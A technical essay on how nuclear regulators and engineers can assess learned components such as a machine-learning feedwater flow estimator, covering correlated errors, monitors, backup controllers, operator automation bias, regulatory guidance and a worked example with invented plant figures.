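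Two networks trained on the same data can fail together even if different teams built them. Suppose the plant spends 0.2 percent of its time in a state that the records barely cover, and half of all networks trained on those records go wrong there. Each network is then wrong 0.1 percent of the time on average. Two networks picked at random are both wrong 0.05 percent of the time (0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 500 times the rate if their errors were independent (0.001 × 0.001). If the records leave the state out and every network goes wrong there, a second network adds no protection.

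*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment from long before machine learning, in which Knight and Leveson tested programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of these programs gave less than half of the reliability gain expected from independent failures.

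Similar architectures also produce similar errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran image-recognition models on 2,000 pictures from a driving simulator and counted missed objects and false detections. One model was wrong on 19.4 percent of detections. When they added a model from the same family, both were wrong on 14.5 percent, but when they added one of a different design instead, both were wrong on 7.8 percent. Five models of different designs were all wrong on 4.4 percent. If their errors were independent, five models with similar error rates would all be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

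Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied a task more like estimating feedwater flow, in which models calculate a number from a table of measurements. They trained several kinds of model on the same 16,512 records of Californian house prices. The errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, some strongly. They then trained eight models of one kind, each with a different input removed, and the errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. Part of this correlation would remain even with perfect training, because house prices depend on things the records leave out. A flow estimator has the same limit if its sensors don't measure something that affects the flow.

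Two different networks can also share a faulty input. If both read a steam pressure sensor that has drifted, both estimates will be off. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI models that vote on the same faulty evidence.

Channels bought from two different suppliers may still fail together. In a presentation on advanced reactors, de Peralta and Hutton (2026) warn that vendor diversity does not guarantee real diversity and may hide common cause failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may not hold for small flow estimators, but it is a reason to test both channels on the same cases and count how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure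 Across Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar audit.

Imperfect diversity is still useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton showing that several versions of a program can improve reliability without being independent, and the drop from 19.4 to 4.4 percent in the driving simulator was large. Reviewers can credit diverse learned channels with the improvement measured in joint tests for each plant state, but they shouldn't multiply the channels' failure probabilities.

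### The study of gauge reading and fire watch

*Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021), from Idaho National Laboratory, is the nuclear study that deals most directly with this problem. It examines two jobs that a camera and an image-recognition model could take over from plant staff. These are reading analogue gauges, including from an angle, and fire watch, in which a person looks out for fire. The study assumes the worst case, in which the system replaces equipment that matters to safety, and compares that system with the requirements for digital safety systems.

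Developers often train such models on large public collections of pictures and videos, and can't always tell how much the collections overlap. Two suppliers could therefore sell fire detectors that learned from many of the same videos. Al Rashdan and colleagues call the independence of such models "questionable". Two developers may also adapt the same existing model, so that both products inherit its weaknesses.

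In the researchers' example, a network trained on pictures in which a firefighter often stands near the fire starts to label firefighters as fire. A second network trained on the same pictures could make the same mistake, and a vote between the two would confirm it. It would be more dangerous if both networks missed an unusually coloured fire.

Overlap between the training and test pictures can also lead the plant to overestimate the model's accuracy, because the model will score better on pictures it was trained on than on new ones.

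The study by Al Rashdan and colleagues gives a good reason to ask suppliers for evidence of diversity, but it can't provide a value for *β* because it did not measure the overlap between any two collections or count shared errors.

Proposed safeguards include using models with different architectures and datasets, pairing a visible-light camera with an infrared one, or adding a completely different system, such as a thermal camera for fire watch. The last option is the most convincing, because there is no reason to expect a device that works on another physical principle to fail on the same pictures.

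For the feedwater estimator, the equivalent is a conventional flow meter. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The heat balance can use the higher flow, because overestimating power keeps the reactor below its limit. The feedwater controller can't safely default to either reading, because too much water and too little are both hazards. It could hold the valve still and alert an operator.

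### Automatic checks on the output

The simplest monitors compare a value with fixed limits. A range limit rejects a flow reading of 300 percent but accepts one that is 4 percent too low. A rate limit rejects sudden jumps, though some real changes are sudden too. During the deliberate start-ups at Purdue University's reactor, for example, a tight rate limit would have raised alarms on correct readings.

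A watchdog timer restarts a computer that has frozen or become too slow. Al Rashdan and colleagues consider separate hardware timers the most reliable kind. They also describe a test that can reveal a corrupted program by feeding the model a stored picture and comparing its output with the expected output. Neither the timer nor the test would find the pump-out error.

A physics model can do better. Apart from small drains, water that enters a steam generator either leaves as steam or stays there, so engineers can calculate the mismatch

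*r = Ŵ − Wₛ − dM/dt*

where *Ŵ* is the estimated feedwater flow, *Wₛ* is the measured steam flow, and *dM/dt* is the rate at which the mass of water in the steam generator changes. With perfect measurements, an estimate that is 4 percent low gives a mismatch of −4 percent.

Suppose random measurement noise in the mismatch has a typical size of 1 percent. To keep false alarms to one check in 100,000, the alarm limit must be about 4.4 percent. A single check then catches the 4 percent error only about a third of the time. Averaging 60 independent readings lowers the limit to about 0.6 percent. A constant calibration error of 1 percent in the steam flow meter would not average out, so the limit would need to be about 1.6 percent.

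This monitor could therefore protect the feedwater controller from the 4 percent error, but it couldn't show that the heat balance is accurate to 0.5 percent. It would also be much less useful if the estimator used the same steam flow reading as an input. It works less well in fast transients, when steam bubbles in the water change the measured level without changing the mass of water.

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether a model's inputs resemble its training data. A simple version scales the current sensor readings, measures their distance from the nearest training example, and raises an alarm if that distance is too large. A stopped pump is easy to detect if pump speed is an input, because the readings are then far from every training example. The detector may miss the stopped pump if no input shows the pump's state.

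The detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the estimator's answer is wrong. In the fuel temperature experiment by Chen and colleagues, 73 of every 100 alarms from a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have been on correct answers, and the detector would have let through wrong answers on 24 of every 100 familiar inputs. The network in that experiment was deliberately inaccurate, and a well-made estimator should do much better on familiar inputs. Reviewers can credit such a detector with keeping the estimator inside its tested range if tests show that the detector recognises each way inputs can fall outside that range.

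Uncertainty estimates based on disagreement between networks can miss errors that the networks share. Nagao and Machida's results can be used to estimate how well disagreement works as an alarm when their first model makes the detections and a second one checks them. Their totals imply that the first model gets roughly 194 of every 1,000 detections wrong.

| Checking model | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
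|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative | 49 | 145 | 38 |
| Different design | 116 | 78 | 77 |

The different design catches more than twice as many errors, but it also raises twice as many false alarms and still misses 40 percent of the first model's errors.

### The burden of false alarms

A monitor that checks once a second makes 31,536,000 checks a year. Even a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 checks would produce about 315 false alarms a year, nearly one a day. If the estimator goes wrong once a year and the monitor catches it, only 1 alarm in 316 is genuine. Twenty such monitors would produce about 17 false alarms a day.

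Engineers can require an alarm condition to last for several checks before the system alerts operators. This filters out false alarms caused by independent random noise, which would almost never occur three times in a row. But many false alarms have a lasting cause, such as a drifting sensor or an unusual but harmless plant state, and waiting doesn't remove those.

Loosening the limit reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more errors. Reviewers therefore need suppliers to report both the false alarm rate and the share of errors caught at the same monitor setting, along with the number of checks per year and the plant states tested.

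### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also limit the effect of a wrong output. If a limiter caps a learned component's adjustment to a conventional flow reading at 1 percent, the component can't add a larger error, whatever its inputs. Reviewers then need to check the limiter, which is a few lines of ordinary code, and the effect of a 1 percent error.

A larger version of this idea keeps a conventional controller ready to take over. Valiaveedu uses the name "Guardian Angel" for a deterministic backup that runs in parallel with the AI system, with a switch between them. The AI system can then improve efficiency while the backup maintains safety. He presents the concept without test results and notes that aerospace researchers have worked on a similar arrangement, called run-time assurance, in which a separate safety monitor keeps a system within bounds.

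The mechanism that switches from the network to the backup needs as much attention as the backup itself. In Valiaveedu's scheme, normal operation continues while the system is in a regime it can handle with enough certainty. If the network's own confidence were used to measure that certainty, the plant would keep relying on the network when it was confidently wrong. The measured water level, or electrical contacts that show whether each pump is running, would be a better trigger.

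The switch must also act early enough. If the level can rise by at most *v* per second and the takeover lasts *t* seconds, including the time the valve needs to move, then

*switching level ≤ trip level − v × t*

Suppose the reactor trips when the level is 15 points above its set value, the level can rise 0.2 points a second, and the backup takes 30 seconds to take over. The level can rise 6 points during the takeover, so the backup has to start by the time the level is 9 points above its set value.

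The backup must not use the learned flow estimate, or it will open the valve too far as well. A controller that uses only the measured level avoids this but usually controls less smoothly, because a rise in steam demand can briefly push the measured level up even though the steam generator is losing water. Engineers therefore have to test the backup in the transients where it would take over, and they may want to leave it in control until an operator switches back. With the test results, reviewers can credit the backup against any wrong estimate that triggers the switch to it in time, whatever caused the error.

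### Leaving the protection system alone

A conventional protection system limits the damage if everything else fails. When an overfilling steam generator reaches its high-level limit, the protection system acts on its own level sensors, whatever caused the overfilling. A review can credit the system with ending the transient but not with preventing it, so the question about accident frequency remains.

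Al Rashdan and colleagues list three kinds of independence for safety systems: physical, electrical and communications. A learned flow estimator could satisfy all three and still affect the protection system through calibration. If the flow estimate is 1 percent low, the heat balance shows 99 percent power when the reactor is at 100 percent. If technicians then adjust the neutron flux channels to match, the channels will also read 1 percent low, and a trip set at 109 percent will occur at about 110 percent of actual power.

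If technicians calibrate all four channels against an estimator that is wrong, all four will have the same error, even though they contain no learned software and share no cable with the estimator. The plant can address this by calibrating against a conventional flow meter, or by showing that the trip limits already allow for the estimator's error in every plant state where technicians calibrate.

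The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), a draft for the most safety-significant digital systems, argues that diverse control systems add complexity and cost, and don't deal adequately with every source of common cause failure. The institute is an industry body whose members would save money if the NRC asked for less diversity. But the calibration example supports the point about common cause failure, since four more flux channels from another manufacturer would receive the same wrong adjustment.

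### Why a human check may fail

Operator checks are a common last line of defence, but they can be weakened by *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated outputs instead of looking for independent evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which people don't act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, an operator might ignore a rising water level because the flow display looks normal (omission), or open the feedwater valve because the display shows too little flow (commission).

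The best numbers come from medicine. Stein describes a randomised study in 13 American states in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI model. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In another experiment, researchers gave junior doctors wrong computer readings of heart traces, and the doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent.

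If the figures from the 13-state study applied to other tools, a tool would improve people's performance on average as long as it behaved like the accurate model in more than about 72 to 80 percent of cases. A flow estimator that is right 99.9 percent of the time would be well above that threshold. Operators using it would perform better on average but worse during a pump outage, when they most need their own judgement.

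Pilots have shown the same weakness. In cockpit simulations that Stein cites, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. A plant therefore can't rely on operators saying in interviews that they would check the level first, and has to test them in a simulator with a wrong estimate.

Stein's summary reports most of the effects without sample sizes, and none of the people studied were running a reactor. Reactor operators train often in simulators and follow written procedures, which may protect them to some extent. According to Stein, experts are less prone to automation bias than novices but not immune.

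A plausible error is also harder to find than the ones in these experiments. The doctors could check the heart trace, but a low flow estimate is consistent with the pump speeds and pressures it came from. To find the error, the operator has to check the steam flow and water level, and needs a reason to do so. After 300 false alarms, the operator may not check them even when an alarm is genuine.

A second operator helps less than if the two operators' mistakes were independent. In that case, operators who each miss one error in ten would both miss only one in a hundred. But Stein cites experimental evidence that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Two operators who look at the same screen share an input, as do two networks that read the same sensor.

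Engineers who use AI in safety reviews, Stein's main concern, can make the same mistakes. An engineer might ask a document assistant whether the safety analysis report covers excess feedwater with a pump out of service. If the assistant finds no such case, the engineer may conclude that there isn't one, even though the report describes it in different words.

Some measures help. In the research Stein reviews, training that exposed people to deliberate automation failures worked better than warning them that failures were possible. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but requiring people to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Stein also recommends structured independent verification and regular practice in doing the work by hand.

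Al Rashdan and colleagues' reliance on people is easier to justify. If a camera system that reads a gauge once a day fails and reports the failure, operators can go back to reading the gauge on their rounds. This works because they know about the failure and read the gauge directly. If the system instead keeps showing yesterday's reading as today's, operators have no reason to check the gauge.

A review can reasonably credit operators with catching a wrong output if they have an instrument that doesn't depend on the learned component, a clear signal to check that instrument, and enough time to act, and if simulator trials show them catching wrong outputs under those conditions. A flow estimate that is 4 percent low and triggers no alarm doesn't give operators that signal, so the plant would have to add one before a review could credit them with catching the error.

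## Reviews that have no earlier analysis to compare with

The different-result test works only if someone has already analysed the plant. Suppose a company designs a reactor without a feedwater flow meter and relies on a learned estimate of the flow from the start. If the estimate reads 4 percent low with a pump out of service, a reviewer can't say whether that failure mode is new, because there is no earlier version of the plant to compare it with.

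The choice of baseline also matters at existing plants. A falsely low reading might count as new when the estimator replaces the meter. Once the safety analysis report covers that reading, the same error from a second estimator with the same weakness would not count as new, even though the reading is just as wrong.

Reviewers of a new reactor or a first-of-a-kind system therefore ask whether the designers have found and controlled the hazards. A draft report on a construction permit for the NRC's reactor safeguards committee gives top priority to the completeness of the risk assessment and hazard coverage. Its next priorities are "cliff-edge" behaviour, in which a small change suddenly makes things much worse, and protection against failure modes that nobody has analysed. The report isn't about AI, but a flow estimator that goes wrong when one pump stops raises these last two concerns.

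Developers often answer such questions in a *safety case*, a document in which they make claims about safety and support each one with argument and evidence. For the estimator, they might claim that the estimate is never more than 0.5 percent low in any plant state where the heat balance uses it. The evidence would be test results from each of those states.

### What three regulators said about AI failures

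In 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published principles for developers and plants in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The document imposes no requirements, and one regulator's approval of an AI system doesn't bind the other two.

The three regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. A flow estimate for the heat balance would probably belong with the uses where failure matters but people have time to check the output. The main danger there is an unnoticed error, so the regulators want a robust way to verify outputs. A learned feedwater controller acts before anyone can check it, so either it has to work or something more robust has to contain its failures.

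An apparently harmless tool can affect safety indirectly. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips unnecessarily more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than it should. The maintenance staff might have found every recommendation sensible when they read it.

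The regulators expect AI systems to fail in some familiar ways and some unfamiliar ones, and they warn that the failures may spread through a plant unexpectedly. They state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They don't think tests alone can give significant assurance, because most AI systems have far too many internal states.

The statement about probability is too strong if read literally, because enough independent trials can set an upper limit on the probability for a stated mix of plant states. But the regulators are right about the states missing from that mix, which a safety case must also cover.

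Because the regulators can't get a trustworthy number for the component, they focus on the equipment around it. They advise engineers to use the simplest technology that will do the job, with "as few unknown failure types as possible", and to pair AI with simple devices that stop unknown failures from causing harm.

Conventional equipment can limit the AI component's inputs and outputs. If every output within the limits is safe, reviewers can rely on the limits instead of the model. This suits a controller that is allowed to move a valve only slightly. It is less useful for the heat balance, where an estimate that is 1 percent low looks like a normal reading.

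The regulators want plants to keep tracking the flow estimator's accuracy and error rates after installation. To measure an error, though, a plant needs to know the true flow. If it removed the flow meter at installation, it needs another independent measurement of flow.

**Modular design.** Developers can divide a system into small parts with separate tasks, so that engineers can trace an error to one part and stop it from affecting the rest. For example, one module could check the sensors, a second estimate the flow, and a third compare that estimate with the water balance. This helps most after someone has noticed an error. If the first module passed on a wrong but believable sensor reading, the second would use it as if it were correct.

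The paper also warns against reusing a module for a new job without checking it again. For example, a plant might install a fire-detection camera system that works in an auxiliary building in a room full of safety equipment. The lighting, equipment and likely kinds of fire there could all differ from those in the training images.

### Gaps in the American guidance

The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to look for where the agency's framework doesn't fit AI, and issued the final report in October 2024. The institute started with the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules and are often more detailed than the rules. It asked whether a plant could use AI within the scope of each guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide would help anyone evaluate the result. According to Nuclear Engineering International,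 the institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

Three of the categories bear directly on failures and testing:

- Guides on testing before a plant starts up list the systems to test but may omit AI systems. If a plant used AI in a safety system, the institute would expect tests of software malfunction and fail-safe design.
- Guides on periodic testing and monitoring assume that people do the work. This category contains the most guides.
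- Guides on safety software are adequate for AI as well, but may need additions.

The institute accepts that an AI system can always produce an anomalous output. It therefore wants fail-safe designs to recognise inputs very different from the development data, identify anomalous outputs, and correct errors or stop them from spreading. These aims are sensible, but they don't include a method for identifying a wrong output that looks plausible, which is the hard part.

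It also describes the standard check in machine learning, which is to confirm that the model's error on data set aside from training is similar to its error in training. The flow estimator would pass this check because the data set aside, like the training data, contain no pump outages. The institute asks for further methods, and its recommendations to the NRC include guidance on systematic testing that covers rare events.

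The rules look flexible because most require a result without specifying who or what must produce it. If a rule requires a plant to complete an action, a machine can often do it. Most rules also leave the method of calculation open. The exceptions are emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well metal resists cracking), for which the NRC requires physics-based models.

At a 2025 event, NRC data scientist Matt Dennis called existing safety and engineering principles a "perfect starting point" for anyone considering AI for a regulated function, according to Nextgov. Flexible rules may allow a plant to use a learned flow estimate, but a reviewer still has to decide how many pump-out tests are enough.

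NRC staff seem to agree that they need to add guidance. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presented nine options that a staff group considered. The group preferred new guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for AI. Its less desirable options included writing new rules, relying on consensus standards and changing nothing. Dennis also observed that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. This is a serious problem for a new reactor, because the reviewer needs to judge completeness above all.

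The newer publications give reviewers only limited help with this. The IAEA's 2025 publication on deploying AI is part of its Nuclear Energy Series, which presents good practices and practical examples. The series is separate from the agency's safety standards, so a developer can learn from the publication but can't cite it as a standard to meet. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a workshop on 15 September 2026 about technical and regulatory considerations for AI, but no guide for reviewing AI.

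### How British reviewers judge software they can't quantify

British law and practice put more weight on the safety case. The operator has to show that it has made risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. For computer-based systems, the operator's justification has two parts, called "legs".

1. *Production excellence* shows that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system.
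2. *Independent confidence-building measures* are a thorough assessment by people independent of the developers, who check whether the finished system is fit for its purpose.

Neither leg depends on a measured failure rate. Good production should prevent or remove most faults, and the independent assessors may find those that remain.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned a study of how well this works for AI. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by the British safety consultancy Adelard, finds problems with both legs. The study is advice to ONR, not ONR policy.

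Production excellence relies on established good practice, and good practice for AI keeps changing. A more fundamental problem is that engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "accurate with a pump out of service" into the parameters of a neural network. In ordinary software, they can trace requirements through the design and into the code, which lets each stage of development catch mistakes from the one before. Developers of a neural network can still check whether the training data cover pump outages, so production excellence remains useful, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it does for ordinary software.

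The independent assessors have a similar problem. They can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program won't crash in certain ways. But they can often test the trained function itself only by feeding in inputs and checking the outputs. A network that is accurate at 70 and 80 percent power could have a narrow dip in its output at 75 percent, and Adelard warns that tests can easily miss such artefacts.

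The consultancy therefore recommends starting with the whole system. It describes three claims an operator could make about an AI component. The examples here apply them to the flow estimator.

| Claim | Example | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| The system can tolerate any failure of the AI | A limiter lets the estimate change the controller's flow signal by no more than 1 percent | Whether every output within the limit is safe for every user of the estimate |
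| Something else prevents the hazard | A backup controller takes over when the water level rises too far | Whether the backup acts in time without using the estimate |
| The AI removes more risk than it adds | The estimator exposes meters that have started to read low | Whether the benefit is real, and whether a simpler device would provide it |

The first claim is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require anyone to know why the model fails. But it only shows that the AI does no harm. Adelard points out that the claim would also hold for a random number generator behind the same limiter. To satisfy ALARP, the operator must also show that the AI component is better than a conventional one.

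A safety case is easier to make for a component with a narrow job. If the component produces a single number, engineers can have some confidence that they have listed its failure modes, such as a value that is too high or too low, but they will still struggle to predict when each will occur. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on detectors for unfamiliar inputs, because they depend on the same training data as the model. The Southwest Research Institute wants designs to include such detectors. An operator can satisfy both by using a simple signal where one exists, such as an electrical contact that shows whether a pump is running.

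ONR has also tested AI safety cases in a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and developers work through a proposed use together. In 2023 it funded this research with CINIF, a British industry group for nuclear control and instrumentation. Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for the systems in the exercise and used them to identify what would be hard to assure. American industry representatives have also asked the NRC to consider sandboxes for AI in safety-related applications, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

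Adelard's list of further research includes a catalogue of AI "pathologies", meaning unwanted behaviours such as hallucination and drift, with guidewords to prompt people during a hazard analysis. Some pathologies have no visible symptoms, and Adelard gives the example of a wrong but highly plausible output.

### Which review is more likely to miss a plausible wrong output?

Suppose one team reviews the flow estimator by comparing it with an existing safety analysis, and another reviews it through a safety case. Neither team knows about the pump-out error.

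The first team considers the feedwater controller. It assumes that the estimate reads low, finds that the valve opens too far, and shows that the plant can cope with the result, which the existing analysis of excess feedwater covers. The team can finish its work without learning that a pump outage causes the error.

An error in the heat balance is harder to catch. An estimate that is 1 percent low doesn't start an accident, so the team will notice it only if someone remembers to check the starting power that the accident analyses assume. If the team has already judged undiscovered software errors sufficiently unlikely, it may not make that check.

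The second team has to support the claim that the estimate is accurate enough in every plant state where the heat balance uses it. When the team lists the evidence by state, it finds no tests with a pump out of service, and it finds this gap before anyone knows that the estimate is wrong in that state.

This works only if the claim is strict enough. If the developers claim only a low average error, the evidence will support that claim and the error will stay hidden. The developers also choose which plant states to list. A long, well-organised safety case can make a missing state harder to notice, because everything the reviewer reads is in order.

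Two teams could estimate how much they have both missed by listing hazardous plant states separately. If the first team finds *a* states, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

*N ≈ ab / m*

If one team finds 20 states and the other finds 15, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are probably still missing. The formula assumes that the teams search independently. If both work from the same plant records, they will tend to overlook the same states, and the true number missing will be higher.

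On balance, comparing with an existing analysis is more likely than a safety case to miss a wrong but plausible output, especially a small, persistent one. Engineers making the comparison can stop once they have shown that a failure is unlikely or that its result is already covered, and the plant's own staff usually make that decision. In a safety case, somebody must defend the output's accuracy, and in Britain independent assessors then challenge that defence. To test this, researchers could put the same error in a component, give it to several teams using each method, and count how many find the error.

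The judgement is slightly unfair because 10 CFR 50.59 is used only to determine whether the NRC must approve a change. A missed error may also do more harm at a new reactor, which has no earlier analysis that could happen to cover it.

Methods from each kind of review can also be useful in the other. Engineers at an existing plant can list their evidence for each plant state before they compare results, and designers of a new reactor can calculate how the plant would respond to the worst output the component could produce.

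## A worked review of a learned feedwater flow estimate

The plant in this review and its figures are invented. It is a pressurised water reactor licensed to produce 2,700 MW of heat. It has two loops, each with a steam generator, a feedwater valve, a controller and a venturi. A venturi is a narrowed section of pipe that measures flow from the pressure drop across it.

Deposits gradually make a venturi read high, so the plant's real power stays below the limit. Nuclear Engineering International estimates the loss at 0.5 to 3.0 percent of output. To recover it, the plant buys a model that estimates the flow in each loop from pressures, temperatures, pump speeds and valve positions. The model uses the same frozen parameters for both loops. The developers left steam flow and electrical output out of the inputs so that a turbine trip or a faulty steam flow meter doesn't directly disturb the estimate.

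In tests, the estimate was within 0.3 percent of the true flow at full power. With one pump out of service and the reactor at 70 percent power, it was 4 percent low. The plant considers three uses:

- **Version A** shows the estimate on an operator display, beside the venturi readings.
- **Version B** also sends it to both feedwater controllers in place of the venturi signals.
- **Version C** also uses it in the heat balance that calculates reactor power.

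The review team lists six failure modes. The estimate can read low, read high, freeze, oscillate, or drift slowly, and the two loops' estimates can be wrong in opposite directions.

### Version A: the operator display

The plant's safety analysis report assumes that operators will control the feedwater valves by hand if a controller fails. This manual control is the only design function the display could affect.

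Any of the six modes could mislead an operator controlling by hand. A frozen estimate may be the worst, because an operator who opens the valve and sees no change in flow may open it further. But the water level and the venturi readings are still on the panel, and using them is part of the procedure.

The team tests each mode with twelve crews in a simulator. Every crew keeps the level within limits, and the slowest takes four minutes, less than the ten allowed in the report. The team screens out version A, so there is no need to compare results.

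The screening is valid only while people use the display as the team expected. Suppose the engineers notice that the estimate is 2 percent below the venturi reading, conclude that the venturi is fouled, and type a correction into the heat balance. They are then using version A for part of what version C does, even though nothing new has been installed, so the correction needs its own review.

### Version B: both feedwater controllers

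The design function is feedwater control. Version B screens in because the two controllers would depend on the same software and trained parameters.

The level measurement limits the harm from small errors. A simple controller of this kind moves the valve until

*Ŵ = Wₛ + K(L₀ − L)*

where *Ŵ* is the estimated feedwater flow, *Wₛ* is the steam flow, *L* is the level, *L₀* is its set value, and *K* is how strongly the controller responds to the level. Once the level is steady, the true feedwater flow equals the steam flow. If the estimate is low by a fraction *b*, the level therefore settles at

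*L − L₀ = bWₛ / K*

With *K* equal to 1 percent of full flow per point of level, an estimate that is 2 percent low at full power raises the level by 2 points. The pump-out error raises it by 2.8 points (4 percent of 70 percent flow). The protection system acts at 15 points above or below the set value, so neither error brings the level close to those limits. A high estimate lowers the level in the same way, and a slow drift moves it gradually. The team still has to check in a simulator that the level doesn't overshoot when the error appears suddenly.

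A frozen estimate is more serious. If it freezes at 100 percent and operators then reduce power to 50 percent, the controller calculates twice as much feedwater flow as steam flow and closes the valve. The level correction is too weak to stop the drop in level before it reaches 15 points. If the estimate freezes at 50 percent and power then rises to 100 percent, the controller overfills the steam generator. An estimate that is far too high also lowers the level, and one that is far too low also causes overfilling.

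The report already analyses a loss of feedwater to both steam generators. It analyses excess feedwater to only one, so the team reruns that case with both valves open. The departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), which measures the margin to overheating, falls from 1.45 to 1.36. This is still above the plant's limit of 1.30, so the result does not count as different under the comparison steps.

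Oscillation is harder to compare with an accident analysis, because an analysis of one overfilling event doesn't cover metal fatigue from repeated swings in flow. Each swing can change the temperature of the metal where feedwater enters the steam generator, and fatigue depends on the number of swings. Suppose the plant's design allows 15,000 swings of a given size over its lifetime. A valve that cycled that strongly every two minutes would use them all in about three weeks.

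The remaining failure mode is disagreement between the two loops' estimates. If one estimate is far too low and the other far too high, one steam generator overfills while the other loses its feedwater. The existing excess-feedwater analysis assumes that the other loop works normally. Changing that assumption might count as revising the analysis, which would be acceptable if the result met the limit. But NEI treats simultaneous feedwater and turbine events as new accidents. On a cautious reading, this combination also needs a new analysis, and therefore a licence amendment.

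Version B also has a likelihood problem, because there is too little operating experience for the team to rate an undiscovered software failure as sufficiently unlikely. In NEI's feedwater example, that outcome means a more than minimal increase in accident frequency, so the plant needs an amendment. NEI lets engineers offset a higher failure likelihood with benefits of the new equipment, but freedom from fouling is a weak benefit here because the level correction already compensates for a fouled venturi.

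The team could avoid most of this with a limiter that keeps the signal to each controller within 3 percent of the venturi reading. An error in the learned estimate could then move the level by about 3 points, or about 6 if the venturi also read 3 percent high. Even opposite errors in the two loops would stay well inside the protection limits. With the limiter and a filter to stop rapid cycling, the plant could probably install version B without an amendment.

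### Version C: the arithmetic of reactor power

Leaving out small terms such as the heat added by the coolant pumps, reactor power is

*Q = W × Δh*

where *W* is the total feedwater flow and *Δh* is the heat each kilogram of water gains as it turns to steam. At full power this plant has a flow of 1,500 kg/s and a gain of 1.8 MJ/kg, which gives 2,700 MW.

If the estimate is 2 percent low, the heat balance uses 1,470 kg/s and calculates 2,646 MW, or 98 percent. Operators raise power until the calculation shows 100 percent. The true power is then

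*2,700 / 0.98 = 2,755 MW*

or 102.04 percent of the licensed limit.

Under Appendix K to the NRC's reactor regulations, analyses of a loss of coolant must normally assume that the reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument error. For this plant, that is 2,754 MW. The 2 percent flow error alone exceeds this allowance by about 1 MW, leaving nothing for errors in the temperature and pressure measurements. If those could add 0.6 percent, a flow estimate more than about 1.4 percent low could put the plant outside the analysed range.

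Some plants have a much smaller margin. The NRC (2007) explains that a plant can ask to raise its licensed power by 1.5 percent if it shows that its power measurement is accurate to 0.5 percent, because it no longer needs the full 2 percent allowance. With that increase, this plant's limit would be 2,740.5 MW, while its analyses would still be based on about 2,754 MW. A 2 percent flow error would then put the reactor at 2,796 MW, 42 MW above the analysed power.

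In version B, the level measurement compensates for a steady flow error, but nothing in the heat balance does. Neutron flux channels calibrated against the heat balance would share the error. The generator would produce about 18 MW more electricity, which is a clue, but the plant bought the estimator to increase output, so staff could easily take the increase as proof that the estimator works.

Most of the other modes do less harm to the calculation. An estimate that is 2 percent high keeps the reactor at about 98 percent power. Rapid oscillation mostly averages out. If the estimate is 2 percent high for one loop and 2 percent low for the other, the total is right, although the controllers still receive both errors. But a slow downward drift of 0.1 percent a month is as bad as a sudden error, because after 18 months it puts the reactor at 101.8 percent power with no single change large enough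 to attract attention.

The 4 percent pump-out error matters less here than its size suggests, because at an indicated 70 percent power it puts the reactor at 72.9 percent, far below the limit. For version C, a small error at full power is more important.

### The ultrasonic meters at Byron and Braidwood

American plants have already had this failure without any machine learning. Byron and Braidwood, two twin-reactor stations in Illinois owned by Exelon, used an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow to correct their venturi readings. They multiplied the venturi flow by a correction factor:

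*C = (ultrasonic flow) / (venturi flow)*

A factor below 1 lowers the calculated power and lets operators raise the real power, which the industry calls "power recovery". According to the NRC, plants did this under 10 CFR 50.59 without an NRC review. NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) lists 30 American reactors with Crossflow meters. Of these, 17 used the meters for power recovery, and the NRC had not specifically reviewed those installations.

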